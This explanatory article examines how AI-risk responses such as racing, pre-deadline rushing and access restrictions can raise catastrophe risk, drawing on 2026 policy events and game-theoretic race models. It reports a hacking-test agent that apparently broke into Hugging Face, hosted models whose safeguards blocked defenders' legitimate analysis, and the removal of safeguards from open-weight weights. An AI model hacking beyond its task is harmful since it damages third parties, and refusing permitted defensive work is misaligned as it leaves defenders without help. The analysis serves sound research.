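# Responses to AI Risk That Increase Risk: Racing, Rushing Ahead of Rules, and Moving Work to Less Careful Developers

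## How a response to danger can add to it

Responses to AI risk are actions that states, regulators and developers of artificial intelligence (AI) take because they believe the technology is dangerous. They include safety testing, voluntary pauses, laws, export controls and attempts to build the technology before a rival does. Most aim to make a catastrophe less likely, but some may make it more likely, and the effect of many is unknown.

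A response to AI risk may increase that risk in three ways. A state may race, giving up safety work for speed because a rival might develop the technology first. A developer may hurry to finish a system before a rule takes effect. And a badly designed restriction may shift users or work to a less careful supplier.

### A fear, a date and a withdrawn product

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called on the industry to "pace the frontier", meaning to slow the development of the most capable systems. When a slowdown came up that week, US President Donald Trump gave China as his reason against it and added that "whoever wins AI wins", according to The News International's *Is AI race with China makes safety second priority?* (2026). According to Garekar's *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (2026), Trump saw AI leadership as a contest between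 the US and China and wanted as little regulation as possible. In a speech to Asian and Pacific leaders that November, he said "we have to be careful" but then promised to oppose any global regulation that would control the technology (The Daily Jagran, *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*, 2026).

This is a plain example of fear of a rival adding to risk, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. A politician can refuse to slow down without speeding up, and the reason he gives in public may not be his real one. Common Dreams' *The 'AI Race' Against China Is a Dangerous, Dishonest Narrative*, an opinion piece, argues that executives and officials use the Chinese threat to justify an unpopular building programme. If that is right, fear is not driving the speed, and calming the fear would not slow development.

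An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour comes from a very large set of numbers, called weights, rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Developers set the weights through training, in which an algorithm adjusts them step by step to improve the program's results on enormous quantities of text and other data. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations, each roughly one addition or multiplication). More compute has tended to produce more capable models, and a company can estimate it in advance, so lawmakers use it to decide which models to regulate. California, New York and Illinois all define a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, a one followed by 26 zeros, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* (2026). Only a handful of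 models were above that threshold in mid-2026, but analysts expected about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The European Union's threshold for extra safety duties is ten times lower, at 10^25.

The EU's duties for general-purpose AI models began on 2 August 2025, but models already on the European market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* (2025). Lawyers call this grandfathering. A developer that launched a model on 1 August 2025 therefore got two more years to comply than one that launched the same model on 3 August. The practical difference was smaller, because the EU could not enforce the new duties until August 2026.

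A coming rule can give developers an incentive to hurry, but it is much easier to find the incentive than a developer who acted on it. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* (Centre for the Governance of AI, 2026) examined the opposite reaction. It found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had caused companies to delay or withhold models, though its data covered only the first ten months of the general-purpose duties. That finding doesn't settle whether any company rushed. The next deadline is 1 January 2027, when New York's RAISE Act takes effect. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the law requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. These duties apply to the company, so finishing a model in December would probably not avoid most of them. How much a deadline encourages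 rushing depends on what the rule exempts.

The clearest recent case of a restriction that may have moved users involves Fable 5, a model that Anthropic released on 9 June 2026. Three days later the US government barred all foreign nationals from using it and a related model, Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to switch off both models for every customer to comply, and it understood the government's worry to be a "jailbreak", a method of getting round a model's safeguards.

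Anthropic could do this because Fable 5 was a hosted model. Its users sent their requests to computers that Anthropic controlled, so the company could refuse or monitor requests and cut off users. The developer of an open-weight model instead publishes the weights, and anyone with suitable hardware can download them, run them privately and alter them. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* explains that the developer can guard its own hosted service, but people who run the weights themselves can remove the safeguards. The developer also cannot take back copies that people have already downloaded.

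On 16 June, four days after the US order, the Beijing company Z.ai announced an open-weight model called GLM-5.2, at a fraction of Fable 5's price. Analysts interviewed in *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (Gordon, 2026) expected the order to push customers towards Chinese open-weight models. The US had lifted the order by 2 July, when the Reuters reporters Chen and Soni reported that some experts thought the US curbs had fuelled demand for GLM-5.2. One analyst expected "partial routing, not overnight replacement".

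The measured shift was smaller than the story suggests. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a study on a personal website, tracked traffic on OpenRouter, a service through which software developers reach many companies' models. Anthropic's share fell from 20.7% in the week of 9 June to 17.6% in the week of 23 June, while Z.ai's rose from about zero to 6.7%. But Anthropic had only 19.1% in the week before Fable 5 came out, so about half of the fall was the loss of a temporary gain from that launch. The five Chinese suppliers in the data had a combined 67.6% of traffic in the week of the order and 65.8% two weeks later. The listed suppliers account for only about 95% of traffic in that later week, so the 65.8% figure may be slightly off. Still, Z.ai seems to have taken much of its new share from other Chinese companies, as an attractive new product would with or without an American ban.

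The evidence on whether Z.ai is a less careful supplier is mixed. In tests reported by The Next Web, the safety non-profit SaferAI found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or hazardous biology tasks, whereas Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not complete the hacking test. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation called GLM-5.2's record on safeguards and security mixed. It found the model weaker than American models at blocking sensitive biological questions, but possibly more resistant to jailbreaks than other Chinese open-weight models. A company's nationality is a poor guide to how careful it is. The three companies that outside reviewers failed in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) were xAI from the United States, DeepSeek from China and Mistral from France.

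### The direction of a response

A response to AI risk backfires if it makes the total probability of catastrophe, from every source and every developer, higher than it would have been if nobody had made the response. A later rise in danger does not show that the response backfired. AI danger might rise in the year after a new law because models became more capable, and the law might still have kept the rise smaller than it would have been.

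A response can therefore do visible harm and still reduce risk on balance. As an invented example, suppose that 1,000 people would use a hosted model to attempt something dangerous, and that a restriction stops 900 of them. The other 100, a share economists call *leakage*, switch to an open-weight model without safeguards, where each is three times as likely to succeed. Those 100 people are now as dangerous as 300 were before, and a journalist could report that the restriction made them more dangerous, yet the total danger has fallen by 70%. If 400 people had switched, the danger would have been equivalent to 1,200 of the original users, and the restriction would have backfired. Formal models of rules that make things worse turn the same reasoning into a break-even formula.

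In July 2026, an autonomous AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models and datasets. Its security staff tried to analyse the attack with leading hosted models, but the work required submitting real attack code, and the models' safeguards blocked it because they could not tell an investigator from an attacker. The staff ran the analysis on GLM-5.2 on their own machines instead. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that this is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". That reasoning is sound, because defenders publish complaints when safeguards block them, while attackers who give up after a refusal do not. Anyone who counts only the complaints will overestimate how often responses backfire. A regulator can just as easily make the opposite mistake by counting the dangerous requests that a rule blocked without learning about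 the ones that moved elsewhere.

### Accident risk and rival risk

Two different dangers prompt most of these responses. *Accident risk* is the danger that the technology itself causes a catastrophe, whoever builds it, and it is a reason to go slowly. The attack on Hugging Face was a small example of what people worry about. OpenAI later found that its own agents, which it was testing for hacking ability, had likely carried it out. *Rival risk* is the danger that an actor sees in a competitor getting the technology first, and it is a reason to hurry.

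A single warning that AI will be decisive and may escape human control gives a government reasons for both haste and care. This can go wrong, as in the following example with made-up numbers. Suppose a state believes that rushing would add 5 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophic accident and take 20 points off the chance that its rival wins. It considers a rival's victory half as bad as a catastrophe. Rushing then adds 5 points of expected harm and removes 10 (20 × 0.5), so the state rushes. After an adviser delivers the warning, the state raises its estimate of the added accident risk from 5 points to 8, but it also decides that losing to the rival would be 0.7 times as bad as a catastrophe. Rushing now adds 8 points of harm and removes 14, so the case for it is stronger than before. If the adviser had persuaded the state only about accidents, and moved that estimate from 5 to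 12, the state would have chosen care, because rushing would have added 12 points of harm and removed 10.

Amodei asked the industry to slow down, but only as much as it could without letting China catch up. He has also warned for years about what authoritarian governments could do with advanced AI. In Beijing, the limit attracted more attention than the request. Qi (2026), in the state-run Global Times article *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, cited Chinese experts as saying that American advocates and opponents of a slowdown shared the aim of containing China. A rival can therefore interpret an appeal for caution as a plan to stay ahead. Scholars of arms races have studied this kind of mutual alarm using the spiral model.

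The two risks also overlap. A state that believes its rival is careless has a safety reason to develop advanced AI first, since an accident in the rival's laboratory could harm everyone.

### Where people disagree

**Restrictions and warnings tend to backfire.** David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, praised GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and concluded, as Chen and Soni reported, that "we cannot afford to do things that slow our companies down". Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, argued that the country would lose its edge to China under a moratorium. The argument is strong if dangerous work moves easily and goes to less careful people. But a smaller American lead, though a loss to the United States, doesn't automatically make catastrophe more likely, so the argument also needs a reason to think it would, which politicians seldom give.

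The best evidence that caution mostly works suggests that a rival would also slow down if the leader did. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese developers six to seven months behind American ones, and estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow so closely. Followers learn from the leaders' released models, published ideas and proven techniques. If American companies held new models back for six months of testing, Chinese companies would have six months' less progress to learn from, and the gap might hardly change. Limits on American computing power would shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it. These estimates come from one analysis, and they bear more directly on the fear of losing the lead than on safety.

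Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI, argues in GZERO Media's *The high-stakes race to control AI, with Ben Buchanan* that the United States should build a technological lead over China and then use it to put safety first. A lead does give its holder time to work on safety, but the holder may not use it that way, and the companies' record so far is discouraging. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that reviewers for the Future of Life Institute concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause at dangerous thresholds. A government might behave better than companies that compete with each other, but it would face the same temptation to press on.

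**The direction depends on conditions.** On this view, whether risk rises or falls depends on which restriction is imposed, on whom, and what alternatives are available. Anthropic took a version of this view when the government shut down Fable 5. The company objected to the order, but in the same statement it supported a legal power to block unsafe releases, provided that the process was transparent and based on technical facts. The view's weakness is that it can explain any outcome afterwards, so it is useful only if its advocates name the conditions beforehand.

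### What the evidence can show

Researchers use formal models, mostly from game theory, to work out what rational actors would do under stated assumptions. These models can prove that a backfire is possible and show which quantities matter, such as how much worse losing to a rival is than winning, but they don't measure those quantities for the American or Chinese government. In laboratory experiments, real people take part in simplified races, and researchers vary one condition at a time to see its effect. But the participants are seldom heads of government, and they usually play for small sums of money.

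Other industries offer natural experiments, in which researchers use a rule's start date or size limit to compare firms just inside the rule with firms just outside it. These firms face real financial and legal stakes, but it is doubtful whether chemicals, banks or land behave like AI. The record of AI policy up to late 2026 concerns the right technology, but it is short, and several things usually happen at once. In June 2026, for example, an export order and a strong new competitor arrived in the same week. Surveys and forecasts record what experts expect, but they are less useful than they look, because a forecaster who gives a 10% chance of catastrophe may or may not have counted the responses that the forecast itself will provoke.

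## Race models in which rivals trade safety for speed

The best-known formal model of an AI race comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. Armstrong and colleagues republished it in the journal AI & Society in 2016, cautioning that its lessons would hold only if the results persisted in more realistic models. Economists still build on it. For example, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites it for showing how the value of arriving first can weaken the incentive to be safe.

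### Safety as the price of speed

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, which is a random number between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. For example, a team with capability 1.4 that chooses a safety level of 0.9 scores 0.5. It loses to a team with capability 1.2 that chooses a safety level of 0.5 and scores 0.7, and the winner's AI then has a 50% chance of causing a disaster.

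The range of capability, µ, determines how much capability matters compared with cutting corners on safety. A team can gain at most one point by dropping every precaution. If µ is 10, differences in capability usually outweigh that point, and if µ is 0.1, corner-cutting decides nearly every race.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is *enmity*. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who wins, and a team with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium under each of three assumptions about what the teams know. In a Nash equilibrium, no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

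Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety level s by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to the team, because the AI works with probability s and the team values its own success more than a rival's by e. The expected gain is therefore εse/µ. But the team would have won anyway in 1/n of cases, and in those cases the cut makes a disaster more likely by ε, for an expected loss of ε/n. The team stops cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, at s = µ/(en).

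If each team knows its own capability, x, but not its rivals', weak teams take more risk than strong ones. A strong team can expect to win without skimping on safety. A weak team wins only if its rivals are weak too, so it seldom faces the extra danger it creates. The equilibrium safety level is x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1, where n is the number of teams and e is the level of enmity between them.

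When every team knows every capability, only the gap Δ between the top two teams matters. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up would have to lower its own safety to s − Δ to overtake it, and winning would then be worth s − Δ to the runner-up. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e) to the runner-up, where e is the enmity between the teams. The runner-up therefore gives up if s is no higher than Δ/e, and the leader chooses that level, or 1 if Δ/e exceeds 1. With a gap of 0.3 and enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. With enmity of 0.5, the same gap allows a safety of 0.6 and the chance of disaster falls to 40%.

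Averaging over all the capabilities that the teams might have gives the overall chance of disaster:

| What the teams know | Winner's safety level (maximum 1) | Overall chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | µ/(en) | 1 − µ/(en), or 0 if µ ≥ en |
| Their own capability, x | x/(en − e + 1) | 1 − nµ/[(n + 1)(en − e + 1)] if µ < en − e + 1; otherwise (en − e + 1)^n / [(n + 1)µ^n] |
| Every capability, so the gap Δ | Δ/e | 1 − µ/[e(n + 1)] if µ < e; otherwise the same plus (µ − e)^(n+1) / [e(n + 1)µ^n] |

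With two teams, a capability range of 2 and enmity of 1, µ/(en) is 2/2 when the teams have no information, so both choose complete safety and the risk is zero. With private information the risk is 2²/(3 × 2²), or one in three. With public information it is 1 − 2/3 + 1/12 = 5/12, or about 42%. The other figures below use the same formulas and a capability range of 2.

| Teams | Enmity | No information | Private information | Public information |
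|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Lower enmity between teams reduces the danger wherever there is any. Going from two teams to five raises the danger in every tabulated case, most of all when no team knows its own or its rivals' capabilities, because a team with a one-in-five chance of winning seldom bears the consequences of its own recklessness. In other cases, more teams can reduce the danger. When each team knows only its own capability, the capability range is 5, and enmity is 0.5, two teams produce a 3% risk and five teams only 1.3%. Only weak teams take risks with safety under those conditions, and the most capable of five teams is unlikely to be weak.

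The most noted finding is that information makes the race more dangerous. Risk is always lowest when teams have no information about capabilities, although the zero risks in the table are sensitive to the model's parameters. With two teams and enmity of 1, narrowing the capability range from 2 to 1.5 raises the no-information risk from 0 to 25%. Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI research in 2013 was close to the no-information case, because organisations knew their resources but not how hard AI would be. Whether private or public information is more dangerous varies with the parameters. For two teams with a capability range of 1 and enmity of 0.5, the risk is about 56% if capabilities are private and 42% if they are public.

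None of these percentages is a forecast, and the one-for-one exchange of safety for speed is an assumption. Teams in the model cannot merge, make agreements or stop. Still, the model shows that teams can choose a dangerous race even when they all prefer safety to disaster and none of them is irrational or mistaken.

### Publishing capabilities when small leads decide the race

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the highest score always wins, however slim the margin. Real research involves luck, and Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, put luck into the model. They study two states, and replace the certain victory with a *contest function*, a formula that turns scores into chances of winning. If the states' scores are k₁ and k₂, state 1 wins with probability

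exp(m·k₁) / [exp(m·k₁) + exp(m·k₂)].

The number m is the *decisiveness* of the race. A state that leads by 0.2 has a 55% chance of winning if m is 1, a 77% chance if m is 6 and a 98% chance if m is 20. As m grows without limit, the model approaches the one Armstrong and colleagues described.

Races are usually more dangerous when they are more decisive, meaning that a small advantage is more likely to determine the winner. This gives states a strong reason to give up a little more safety. When luck matters more, they keep their precautions because giving up safety barely improves their chance of winning. Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that risk rises with decisiveness whenever capabilities are unknown or private, unless risk is already zero. For public capabilities, their proof covers only the two extremes of decisiveness, but their simulations also show risk rising sharply.

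Publishing states' capabilities has two opposite effects. States that discover a wide gap compete less, since the laggard can see that cutting corners won't help, while states that discover they are close cut corners drastically. Which effect is larger depends on decisiveness, or how much a small lead affects who wins. When decisiveness is low, close rivals gain little from recklessness, so publication adds little danger between them and still reduces competition between unequal rivals. Under secrecy, a weak state that cannot see how far behind it is may keep cutting corners. When decisiveness is high, the added danger between close rivals outweighs the benefit of publication. With a capability range of 1.44 and enmity of 0.9, public information was safer than secrecy below a decisiveness of 6 and more dangerous above it.

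A decisiveness of 6 isn't extreme, since a state with a lead of 0.2 would still lose almost a quarter of the time. But publishing doesn't always add much risk. For the same range and enmity, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give a risk of about 49% under both private and public information when the better score always wins. AI companies publish test scores for the models they release but keep those of unreleased models private, so the current race falls somewhere between the two conditions.

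Emery-Xu and colleagues' historical examples are less convincing than their algebra. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built quickly, then learned in 1961 that it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that credible disclosure might have prevented a dangerous race. Yet by 1965 the United States had more than 1,000 missiles, so most of the build-up came after it learned it was ahead.

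They also use the atomic bomb to illustrate rising decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ran from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists still published important results openly. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, the Americans and British expected success, and funding had increased greatly. The US later carried out the first nuclear test although the physicist Edward Teller had worried that such a reaction might ignite the atmosphere. The sequence fits the model, but the United States had also entered the war in the meantime, which presumably raised enmity too. According to a source that Emery-Xu and colleagues cite, the Manhattan Project also went on taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose, which fear of Germany cannot explain.

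In the basic model only the winner can cause a disaster, but in practice every AI developer runs tests that may go wrong. When Emery-Xu and colleagues extend the model so that the loser's precautions also count towards overall safety, safety falls because each state gets less of the benefit of its own care, as with any public good. In the no-information case with enmity of 0.9, if winner and loser count equally, each state's safety level is 55% of what it would be if only the winner mattered (unless the level in the winner-only case was at the maximum).

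### When a laggard gambles

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a leader with a visible gap of at least e can maintain complete safety. That supports Ben Buchanan's argument that the United States should build a lead over China and use it to improve safety. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary working paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), reaches a less reassuring result because its model lets the laggard deploy the technology too.

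In the model, two states each have a level of knowledge from 1 to 3, and in every period each has some chance of moving up a level. A state can wait, deploy the most powerful version of the technology its knowledge permits, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The more powerful version carries a higher risk of disaster, but at level 3 the technology is safe. Each state's payoff is −1 if there is a disaster, −e if it loses, and 0 if it wins.

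A laggard that is sure to lose if it waits is in a more extreme situation than the one in the paper. Its crude version might have a 3% chance of winning and an 11% chance of causing a disaster, which is one of Stafford and colleagues' illustrative values. With enmity of 0.9, the chance of victory is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 points. A disaster is only 0.1 worse than the defeat the laggard expects anyway, so that risk subtracts 0.1 × 11 = 1.1 points, and the laggard gambles. With enmity of 0.5, it would gain 1.5 points and lose 5.5, so it waits.

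Contrary to the usual intuition about close races, a laggard that catches up may become more careful, since it can now get the same performance from a version it understands better. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, the shared risk falls when the laggard catches up if the rivals are highly adversarial and the laggard is already fairly capable. If the rivals are only moderately adversarial, or the laggard is weak, the laggard holds back until it has caught up, so a clear lead is safer. Participants in a simplified laboratory race also behaved less safely when they were behind, according to an exploratory analysis in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026).

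The leader may also become less careful, sometimes deploying a riskier version to finish the race before the laggard causes a disaster. This is the closest these models come to a safety argument for racing, and it has merit, since moving first can be less dangerous for everyone if a reckless rival is about to act. But the rival is reckless only because enmity is high and it is losing, so extending the lead may produce the behaviour that later justifies haste. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers trail by six to seven months, which makes them look more like capable laggards than hopeless ones. Stafford and colleagues caution against simple advice to widen or narrow a gap, and suggest that reducing enmity may do more good.

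### Safer technology, used more recklessly

Making the technology safer can also increase the danger if people respond by using it less carefully. Stafford and colleagues find this effect, called *risk compensation*, in a race with one leader and one laggard.

With enmity at 0.3, the states' behavior depends on the chance of disaster each time the most powerful available version is deployed. If that chance is above about 20%, there is an equilibrium in which both states wait while one is ahead and use only the weaker version if they draw level. Between about 17% and 20%, the laggard still waits, but both states deploy the most powerful version if they tie. Below about 17%, both deploy it at every stage. Cutting the chance of disaster from 21% to 16% would thus move the states from the most cautious of these patterns to the most reckless. Total risk is lowest when the powerful version is either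 very safe or so dangerous that neither state deploys it.

This is a backfire in the strict sense, caused by safety research. It happens only when a safety improvement is large enough to change states' behaviour but too small to offset the risk that change adds. Once states deploy their most powerful versions regardless, every further improvement lowers the total risk. States reach this point sooner when enmity is high, because hostile rivals would deploy anyway. Risk compensation is therefore least worrying in the most hostile races, and safety research should help to the extent that AI developers already release their strongest systems.

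Some of the precision comes from the model's assumptions. Stafford and colleagues assume only three levels of knowledge, and where several equilibria exist they report the least dangerous one, so real rivals might behave more dangerously. They prove the risk-compensation result for tied states and calculate it numerically for unequal ones. The pattern held when they added a third competitor and when they removed the perfectly safe final level.

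### What a warning changes

All these models represent fear of a rival as enmity, and more of it never reduces the danger. In the two-team example with public information, doubling enmity from 0.5 to 1 raises the risk from 23% to 42%. Emery-Xu and colleagues distinguish two sources of enmity. States may already be bitter rivals, or the technology may be so powerful that losing the race for it to anyone would be a serious blow. They argue that a state developing the next fighter jet would cut few corners even against an enemy, because the loser is only slightly worse off. So a speech claiming that AI will settle who rules the world can raise enmity without making anyone dislike the other side more. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes a possible outcome in which officials tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control because they find lagging behind unacceptable.

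The model of Armstrong and colleagues has no separate variable for how dangerous the teams believe the technology to be, so it cannot show directly what happens when that belief changes. It fixes the value of a disaster at 0, and the probability of a disaster depends only on the winning team's precautions.

The model can still represent some warnings as changes in enmity, which is the harm of losing divided by the harm of a disaster. If each rival government rates the harm of losing at 50 and the harm of a disaster at 100 (the units are arbitrary), enmity is 0.5. Suppose a warning convinces both that the harm of a disaster would be 200. Enmity falls to 0.25, and the risk in the example falls from 23% to 12%. If the same warning also convinces them that the harm of losing would be 150, enmity rises to 0.75 and the risk rises to 33%.

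A warning that safety work is slow could do harm even if it doesn't mention rivals. If each unit of safety reduces speed twice as much as the teams had thought, the effect on their choices is the same as halving the capability range. In the example with enmity of 0.5, the risk then rises from 23% to 42% with public information, and from 19% to 56% with private information, because cutting safety now gains more speed. This conclusion follows from rescaling the scores in Armstrong and colleagues' model, though they don't draw it themselves. It assumes that the teams believe the warning and keep racing.

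Accident risk plays a slightly larger role in the two later models, where it mostly encourages care. Emery-Xu and colleagues vary how bad a disaster would be for a state, on the theory that democracies mind casualties more than autocracies do, and find that expected safety rises or stays the same the worse a disaster would be. In Stafford and colleagues' model, a higher chance of disaster makes states hold back once it passes certain thresholds. Below those thresholds, it does not change their behaviour and only produces more accidents.

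In these papers' models, a warning about AI accidents could cause racing if it raised the perceived harm from losing by a larger factor than the perceived harm from a disaster, or made safety look slower to achieve. The papers don't show that warnings do cause racing, because they contain no evidence about which beliefs real warnings change. Later models that make the shared hazard explicit differ on whether it restrains the racers. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a higher hazard favours slowing down, whereas in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the size of the catastrophe has no effect on the players' decisions.

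## Race models in which fear of catastrophe may or may not stop the race

Five papers from 2025 and 2026 give accident risk a larger role in the players' calculations than Armstrong and colleagues did. In their models, the race usually slows when every player comes to believe that AI is more dangerous than it had thought. But in one model the belief changes nothing, and under some assumptions it makes the players speed up.

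### Stopping when the next step costs more than it earns

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies developing a technology. Each advances at a constant speed until it stops, and cannot restart. A company's profit rises with its own progress and falls with its rival's. The risk of disaster depends on the more advanced company's progress, and a disaster permanently ends both companies' profits. In the basic version, the danger comes only from pushing the technology further, so it disappears once both companies have stopped.

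A company that continues for another month raises all its future profits by some percentage, but it also risks losing all of them. It therefore continues as long as the percentage gain exceeds the chance of disaster. If another month would raise profits by 5% and carry a 3% chance of disaster, the company keeps going. If the chance were 6%, it would stop. In symbols, company 1 continues while

∂ log π(t₁, t₂)/∂t₁ > λ(t₁),

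where t₁ and t₂ are the companies' technology levels, π is company 1's profit and λ is the hazard.

Competition matters because further progress is worth at least as much to a company when its rival is more advanced. The companies therefore develop the technology at least as far as one of them would if its rival had made no progress. They go no further than the point where two equally advanced companies would each want to stop if the other did. This limit holds because each company sees immediately when the other stops, so a company that stops there knows that its rival will have no reason to continue alone.

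Fudenberg and Koh prove that a higher hazard never raises the lower or upper limit of the range in which the leading company stops. In one of their examples, companies compete for shares of a growing prize while the hazard rises exponentially with progress. With their illustrative values, the leading company stops somewhere between 1.9 and 3.5 units of progress. Doubling the hazard at every level of progress lowers that range to between 0.9 and 1.7.

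Suppose the doubled hazard was the true one all along, and the companies had believed it was half as large. If they went to the old upper limit, the chance of disaster would be 95%. A warning that corrected their estimate would lower the limit, and the chance of disaster there would be 63%. The risk would still be that high because each company ignores the harm its own progress does to the other. Two companies maximising their joint profit would have stopped at once.

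### Rivals who notice late or may never stop

Real companies may not learn immediately that a rival has stopped. Fudenberg and Koh add a random delay before the news arrives. Until then, a company that has stopped loses ground and still faces the danger its rival creates. If the delay is long enough, racing forever becomes an equilibrium, and disaster is then certain, though equilibria in which both companies stop still exist. If the news arrives quickly, every equilibrium ends in a stop. Each company would like to stop second but gains little by holding out, so the companies overshoot the upper limit only briefly.

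Distrust does more damage in another version, where each company is either rational or a type that never stops. A company's trust is the probability it gives to its rival being rational. When trust is low, every equilibrium is a race to disaster. At intermediate levels, rational companies may stop together or never stop, depending on what each expects of the other. When trust is high, stopping first is worthwhile even for a company that expects its rival to wait for news, so two rational companies usually stop, though not always. If the odds that a rival is rational are twice the level needed for high trust, the chance that two rational companies race forever is at most one in four.

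Greater danger helps with both problems. The table applies the formulas in *Racing to Ruin* to the paper's main illustration at different levels of hazard. The trust figures assume that news of a stop takes an average of two periods to arrive.

| Hazard per period | Average delay above which the companies may race forever | Trust below which they never stop | Trust above which stopping first pays |
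|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 7 periods | 38% | 38% |
| 1 | 15 periods | 9% | 17% |
| 2 | 35 periods | 2% | 7% |

These figures show the direction of an effect and are not estimates. A hazard of 1 means a 63% chance of disaster within a single period, so a company would stop even with only a slim hope that its rival will follow. The illustration's discount rate is also lower than the model formally requires. Still, contrary to a common worry, rational companies in this model become more willing to risk stopping alongside a rival they distrust when they believe the technology is more dangerous.

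Better monitoring can make a race more likely at first, and less likely once news travels fast enough. Companies can stop on an agreed date, or one can stop and wait for the other to follow. Faster news makes stopping first safer, but it also makes it more attractive to ignore the agreed date and stop only after confirming that the rival has stopped. With a hazard of 1 and trust of about 8%, the companies can stop together if news takes more than about 2.3 periods on average. If it takes between 0.6 and 2.3 periods, they always race. Below 0.6 periods, a company does better by stopping first. Monitoring therefore does harm only in a certain range of trust, and only if it prevents an agreement that the companies would otherwise have reached.

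### Danger that remains after everyone stops

The basic model assumes that stopping ends the danger. Fudenberg and Koh also consider a technology that stays dangerous once someone has built it. Each step then adds a permanent amount to the hazard, and a company stops when the percentage gain in profit falls to

λ′/(r + λ),

where λ′ is the rate at which the hazard grows with progress and r is the rate at which the company discounts future profits. The existing hazard is now in the denominator, so a higher one makes the next step seem cheaper.

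Suppose the discount rate is 5%, and another step would raise profits by 7% but permanently raise the hazard of catastrophe by one percentage point. If the hazard is already 5%, the step costs the company 1/(5 + 5), or 10%, of its expected future profits, so it stops. If the hazard is 15%, the step costs only 1/(5 + 15), or 5%, and the company continues because it has less expected future profit to lose. Fudenberg and Koh call this the "nothing left to lose" effect. In this model, a warning would prolong the race if it convinced companies that the danger was already great but not that further progress would add much to it.

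How much this matters for AI depends on the source of the danger. If the main danger is training a more powerful system with unknown properties, a halt removes it, but a halt leaves much of the danger from systems already in use, or from weights that anyone can download.

The basic model also treats a halt as permanent, whereas real developers could resume. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* models two companies that can each choose any speed, including zero, at any moment. The hazard depends on how far the more advanced company is beyond a safety threshold that rises over time. If the hazard is low, racing is an equilibrium, and equally advanced companies cannot sustain a permanent joint slowdown. The paper also describes equally advanced companies that pause when they are slightly beyond the threshold but race when they are far beyond it. This is probably because the hazard rises ever more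 slowly with distance, so a little more progress adds little danger once they are far beyond the threshold.

### When a shared catastrophe cancels out

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reaches a bleaker conclusion with a short calculation. Two states can each deploy an advanced AI at a cost of I. The AI works as intended with probability π, and its value is then V. The follower receives a share S of that value. If the AI fails, both states suffer a loss of D. Their expected payoffs are:

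- Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

A state that expects either to lead or to follow compares the two payoffs. Both include the same term for catastrophe, (1 − π)D, so it cancels. Leading is better whenever V exceeds I/[π(1 − 2S)], however large D is.

For example, if π = 0.5, S = 0, V = 100, I = 10 and D = 100, the leader expects to lose 10 and the follower 50, so each state prefers to lead. If D rises to 200, the leader expects to lose 60 and the follower 100. Each state still prefers to lead by the same margin of 40, although both would be better off if neither deployed.

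The paper calls the conditions in which states deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region", and shows that this region grows as the danger, D, rises. In the basic model, it grows because greater danger makes more deployments harmful, while the point at which states deploy stays the same.

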